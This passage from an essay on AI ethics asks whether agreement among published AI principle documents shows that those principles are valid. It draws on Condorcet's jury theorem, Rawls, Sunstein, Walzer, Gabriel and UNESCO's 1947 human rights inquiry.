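
The first premise holds only if the documents endorse the same thing under the same name. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six documents and thought beneficence was perhaps the easiest principle to observe in them. But the Montréal Declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", while the IEEE text prioritizes human well-being and the House of Lords committee refers to the benefit of humanity. A program that made eggs cheaper by making life worse for hens might satisfy the IEEE and House of Lords texts but not the Montréal Declaration.

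The second premise moves from organisations, most of them in a few rich countries, to people in general. Some of those with a stake in AI, such as animals and people not yet born, can't endorse anything.

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because it moves from what people believe to what they ought to do. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people could be mistaken, and that past societies accepted serious injustices. A reviewer of ancient Mediterranean legal codes would have found that nearly all permitted slavery. A principle could also be valid even if no document mentions it, as a ban on slavery was at the time.

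The 193 states that adopted UNESCO's Recommendation in 2021 made a commitment, at least politically. But a promise binds only whoever made it, so treating agreement as a promise would make a principle valid only for those states. A more plausible defence is that agreement is evidence. If many people have thought about a question and reached the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right.

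### When agreement is evidence

The best-known version of this idea is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, larger odd-numbered groups are more likely to reach the correct answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

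If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is more often than any one voter. The table shows the results for larger groups and for voters who are each slightly worse than a coin toss.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
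|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose an issuer has a 60% chance of endorsing a principle if it is valid and a 40% chance if it is not. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the principle is valid by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds by about 58, and 84, the number of documents in Jobin's review, would multiply them by about 600 trillion.

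Nobody should be that sure of a moral principle just because 84 organisations have published it, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* similarly calls it untenable to conclude that huge groups are infallible, and suggests that a theorem with that conclusion might be an argument against its own premises.

### Whether the documents meet the conditions

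Many issuers of AI principles borrowed from each other, but their judgements would not be independent even if none had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, a language, concepts or methods. Issuers of AI principles read about the same scandals and drew on much the same academic literature. If the 84 documents were worth only five independent endorsements, they would multiply the odds by about 7.6. That would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 88%, which is a real gain but far from certainty.

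A standard way to repair the independence condition is to ask how often issuers are right given everything they have in common, rather than how often they are right in general. Once the shared influences are fixed, the remaining differences between issuers may well be independent. But if those influences are misleading, each issuer is more likely to be wrong than right. The last column of the table then applies, and adding more documents from the same culture would make the majority less reliable.

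**Competence.** Issuers are probably right more than half the time on simple questions. Most can be trusted to see that a bank should not refuse loans because of skin colour. It is less obvious that they would do better than chance on whether to equalise false positive rates or the reliability of flags. Companies also have an interest in some of the answers, such as whether customers should be able to appeal against an automated decision, and knowing a great deal about AI doesn't correct for that.

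**Sincerity.** An endorsement is evidence only if it depends on what the endorser believes. Suppose companies list fairness mainly because customers expect it, so they would endorse it 90% of the time if it were valid and 80% if it were not. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that fairness is valid by only 1.125, and ten independent ones multiply them by about three. An endorsement that requires a company to give something up, such as a large contract, is stronger evidence because an insincere company would be less likely to make it.

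The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer whatever the voters think, so someone who believes that moral truth is just agreement can't use it to show that agreement is evidence of the truth. The documents also aren't really votes on a yes-or-no question. Jobin and colleagues did not find justice and fairness in 16 of the documents, but that doesn't mean those documents reject the principle.

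Agreement among the documents is therefore some evidence for broad principles, such as that AI should not needlessly harm people. It is much weaker evidence for detailed rules, and the documents also agree less on those.

### Common morality

Several philosophers have argued that people share some moral ground, but they have not claimed that counting endorsements could establish it. Beauchamp and Childress base their four principles on a common morality, which comes closest to a set of norms valid for everyone. It consists of the norms shared by all people committed to morality. Their examples include not killing, not causing suffering, telling the truth, keeping promises and not punishing the innocent.

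They contrast the common morality with particular moralities, such as professional codes, whose more specific norms hold only for some groups. By this standard, the principles of an AI company or a ministry are a particular morality. They may express the common morality, but they may equally express the habits of an industry. Transparency, for instance, could be one way to apply the norm of truth-telling to software, but a society that accepted the norm could still prefer another, such as strict inspection by officials.

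Beauchamp and Childress allow that empirical research could test whether people share the norms of the common morality, but they treat justifying those norms as a separate task. The research would also be hard to design. Their claim covers only people committed to morality, so researchers would have to exclude everyone else. If researchers counted people as uncommitted because they rejected the norms, they would be certain to find agreement among the rest. They would need some other sign of commitment, and they would have to question people rather than collect documents.

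### Overlapping consensus

The political philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens disagree about religion and morality. His answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same political principles for reasons that come from their own beliefs. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge religions.

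Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other because neither side could win, and either might have stopped if it had become strong enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to the principle even if their side became stronger, because they think it is right.

Counting documents can't distinguish an overlapping consensus from agreement that lasts only while it suits the parties' interests. A survey in 2018 would have counted Google's pledge on weapons as an endorsement, but the company dropped the pledge when its circumstances changed. To find an overlapping consensus, researchers would have to learn why each party supports a principle and whether it would still do so if its interests changed.

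Rawls also warned against building political principles by striking a balance between the views people happen to hold. He thought the result would be political in the wrong way, because it would reflect how much influence each view had. Reviewers use a similar method when they count documents and keep the most frequent themes. Rawls instead started from the idea of citizens as free and equal, worked out principles from it, and only then asked whether people with different beliefs could support them.

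This allows few universal principles. Rawls developed the idea for a single democratic society. For relations between peoples, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he wanted principles that decent non-liberal societies could also accept, and his list of human rights was short. It included freedom from slavery and protection from genocide, but not the full set of liberal freedoms.

### Incompletely theorised agreements

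In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges who disagree about the foundations of law often agree on the result of a case and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. Ordinary people do the same. Some want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because the species may yield medicines, but both groups can support the same law.

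People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about particular cases. Sunstein thought this made it possible to write constitutions, since drafters can accept "freedom of speech" without settling what it covers. Most AI principles are agreements of this kind. But a constitution usually comes with courts to decide the cases later, and most AI principles have nothing similar, which was part of Mittelstadt's complaint.

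Reviewers of published guidelines can easily find agreement on abstract principles, but to find agreement on particular cases they would need to compare decisions. If regulators in ten countries had each stopped an employer from using software to read workers' emotions, that agreement would be worth knowing about, even if their reasons differed and none had published a list of principles. Sunstein valued such agreements because they let people live together and revise their views over time. He did not claim that they are valid for everyone, and he accepted that people can agree on something unjust.

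### Thin and thick morality

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer opens *Thick and Thin* (1994) with a 1989 march in Prague, where people carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Watching from abroad, he understood at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying to them, and that they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to privileges for the party elite. He could have joined the march without sharing the marchers' views on how to organise health care or schools.

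Walzer calls what he shared with the marchers thin morality. A thick morality is the full set of values a community has built up through its history, including its ideas about who should get what. Walzer argued that morality is thick from the beginning, rather than starting as thin principles to which people add local detail. The thin part becomes visible only when people from different communities recognise the same wrong, usually in a crisis. Thin morality consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny.

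A heading such as "fairness" in an AI document is often vague rather than thin in this sense. Everyone could name what violated the marchers' brief demands, but two companies that both promise fairness might not agree on a single violation. A better way to look for thin morality would be to collect objections. Researchers could describe a man who spent a month in jail because a face recognition program mistook him for someone else, and ask people in many countries whether anyone had wronged him. If nearly everyone said yes, that would be evidence of a shared prohibition, though a narrow one that wouldn't show what the police should do instead.

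### Gabriel's search for fair principles

Gabriel applied Rawls's approach to AI in the 2020 paper and concluded, for two reasons, that the main task is to find fair principles, not true ones. First, every major moral theory in the Western tradition either has implications that most people find hard to accept or leaves too much undecided, so it is very unlikely that any one of them is the whole truth. Second, even if someone found the true theory, evidence and reasoning alone would probably not persuade everyone else. Building powerful AI around it would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree, which could become a form of domination.

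Gabriel then considers three ways to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept.

One approach is to look for a global overlapping consensus, with human rights as the leading candidate. People support human rights for different reasons, and philosophers have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights not to be harmed, which have wide support, give less guidance about what AI should aim for than rights to goods such as health care, which have less support.

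The second comes from Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing who they are, how rich they are or what they believe, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety, and might also want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strong form of that objection would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people, which goes well beyond the five most common headings in the documents.

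The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure. This can make a principle legitimate, because people have actually endorsed it, but it runs into a problem that Condorcet also discovered. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three principles:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Safety | Fairness |
| B | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
| C | Fairness | Privacy | Safety |

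Groups A and C put privacy above safety, A and B put safety above fairness, and B and C put fairness above privacy. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, but the three form a cycle, so no principle beats both of the others. All three groups could still publish identical lists of principles, so a review would find complete agreement.

Gabriel calls the convergence in the review by Jobin and colleagues promising but thinks it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus. Issuers can support a principle for different reasons, but it is a problem if they mean different things by it. Gabriel's example is fairness, which some people apply only to procedures and others also apply to who gains and who loses. Gabriel also objects that so many of the documents came from companies, when an overlapping consensus should include the people AI affects.

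Gabriel's approach differs from counting documents mainly in its standard for success. For Gabriel, people must still endorse a principle after seeing it in practice, and the process that produced it must not give anyone an arbitrary advantage. The process should also leave room to correct moral errors that are widespread today. A count of documents records what organisations published on one occasion, and does not meet any of these conditions by itself.

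Gabriel's approach still rests on a moral assumption, that people are free and equal, which some religious and political traditions reject. A critic could say that Gabriel has moved the disagreement from the principles to the procedure for choosing them. Gabriel could reply that any such procedure has to assume something, and that equal standing is easier to defend to the people left out than the alternatives are.

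### UNESCO's 1947 inquiry into human rights

The closest precedent for the search for universal AI principles is an inquiry UNESCO carried out while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, hoped for a "single world culture" with its own philosophy. In March and April 1947, his staff sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights to philosophers, political leaders, theologians and institutions, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). Each came with a short history of earlier declarations and a list of rights to consider. These may have steered the answers, much as a ready-made list of themes can steer people who code documents.

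About 60 replies came back, but the exact count is uncertain. Jacques Havet (1947), who ran the project, put it at about 70 in *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, which he wrote to Eleanor Roosevelt, chair of the UN Commission on Human Rights. A committee of experts studied the replies and sent the Commission a report on the grounds for an international declaration.

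The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who contributed an essay, gave the best-known account of how such an agreement was possible. In his 1951 book *Man and the State*, he recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. The Catholic Herald quotes their explanation as "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why."

Maritain had set out the reasoning behind this in a speech to UNESCO in November 1947, later published as a chapter of *The Range of Reason*. He argued that people whose philosophies conflict can still agree on "common practical notions". A Christian and a rationalist, for example, could both accept a democratic charter while disagreeing about its justification. He still said it mattered a great deal who was right about the justification, and he was convinced that his own was the only one solidly based on truth. His view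 resembles Rawls's overlapping consensus, but he limited it to convictions he found among "free peoples", so it was not quite a claim about everyone.

#### How representative the replies were

Half a century later, some scholars treated the inquiry as proof that human rights are universal. The anthropologist Mark Goodale writes in *Letters to the Contrary* that a political theorist told him in 2005 that UNESCO had shown the principles behind human rights were present in every culture. The theorist's source was a 2001 history by Mary Ann Glendon, which relied on a selection of essays that UNESCO had published in 1949. In the archives, Goodale found 22 replies that the 1949 book had left out, along with letters from people who had refused to take part.

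The full set looks very different from a consensus. Only 12% of the essays clearly supported the form and structure of what became the Universal Declaration, and those were all by Americans, apart from one Brazilian. The largest group of replies came from communists, socialists and social democrats who challenged the idea of human rights, including three members of UNESCO's own committee, one of them its chairman, E. H. Carr. Others, including Gandhi, wanted to start from duties instead of rights. Only one of the 57 submissions was by a woman, the prison reformer Margery Fry.

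Few replies came from outside Europe and the Americas, and scholars disagree about what they show. To broaden the inquiry, Huxley had asked Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar, both from India, to write. Goodale thinks neither showed that human rights are consistent with Islamic or Hindu tradition, and that both mainly tried to show that a Muslim or a Hindu could support the ordinary liberal idea of human rights. The UNESCO Courier, by contrast, presents Puntambekar as a critic of the Western emphasis on reason and science.

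The inquiry also had little influence on the Declaration. Most members of the Commission apparently had not known about it, and in December 1947 the Commission voted eight to four against passing the report on to member states. Havet's letter from the same month lists several occasions when UNESCO had informed the Commission, so poor communication may not fully explain the vote. *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* attributes the rejection to stronger political forces on the American side of the young UN system. The states that adopted the Declaration in 1948 did so after negotiating a text, not because a survey had found that they already agreed.

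Goodale's figure of 12% measures support for a particular kind of declaration. A socialist who disliked that kind could still have wanted many of the rights in it, such as the right to work. Goodale also believed before he began that anthropological research counted against universality. But he published the replies, so others can check his reading, and even a generous reader would struggle to find the view of humanity in 57 essays, mostly by Western intellectuals.

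The UNESCO inquiry and the reviews of AI principles both started with texts from people who were easy to reach, and both produced a short list that seemed to show agreement. In the 1990s, scholars could use the UNESCO inquiry as a "trump card" against Asian critics of human rights because few people had looked at how it was done. Reviewers of AI principles have mostly described their methods openly, which makes the same misuse easier to detect.

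### Relativist and universalist replies

Relativists hold that moral standards are valid only within the cultures that produced them. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits gave UNESCO the most sustained argument for this view in 1947. UNESCO left his reply out of the 1949 book, but it became the basis of the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights*. Herskovits argued that people develop as individuals through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. He also thought that nobody had found a scientific way to rank one culture's values above another's. The British art historian Herbert Read doubted that rights could be translated, writing that "the very words cannot be interchanged internationally without ambiguity and misunderstanding".

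If every AI document mentioned fairness, a relativist would conclude only that the word had spread, perhaps because powerful countries and companies had promoted it. People in some places might still have no reason to follow a principle of fairness.

The usual objection is that Herskovits's demand for respect between cultures looks like a universal principle itself. If every standard is valid only locally, a culture that sees nothing wrong with conquering its neighbours has no reason to respect them. Relativists can retreat to the more modest claim that anyone who calls a principle universal should have to prove it, especially if they can impose it on others. This claim is harder to refute, and it fits the history of colonial rule, which was still going on when Herskovits wrote. But it no longer rules out universal principles, and it leaves open who speaks for a culture, since a government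 and its prisoners may describe the same tradition very differently.

Universalists hold that some principles are valid for everyone, whether or not everyone accepts them. They can admit that the replies of 1947 were unrepresentative and that the Declaration owes much to Western thought. The UNESCO Courier argues that the Declaration is Western in form but universal in substance. Later support from other traditions helps this case, though a relativist will answer that any old and varied tradition contains passages that can justify almost anything. Universalists can reply that the same is true of the West, where supporters of human rights had to win the argument against defenders of slavery and absolute monarchy.

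Universalists also don't need everyone to agree. Doctors once disagreed about whether germs cause disease, but the answer didn't depend on where a patient lived. The comparison is imperfect because experiments eventually settled that question, and moral philosophers have nothing as decisive. Still, disagreement alone doesn't prove that a moral question has no answer, and people who agree on one may all be wrong.

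Suppose two societies with no contact had both forbidden punishing people for crimes they did not commit. A universalist could say that both had recognised a moral truth, while a relativist could say that both had the same practical problem, since people who may be punished at random have little reason to obey the law. Either explanation would fit. Either would also fit a principle found in every AI document, although the issuers of those documents could also have copied it.
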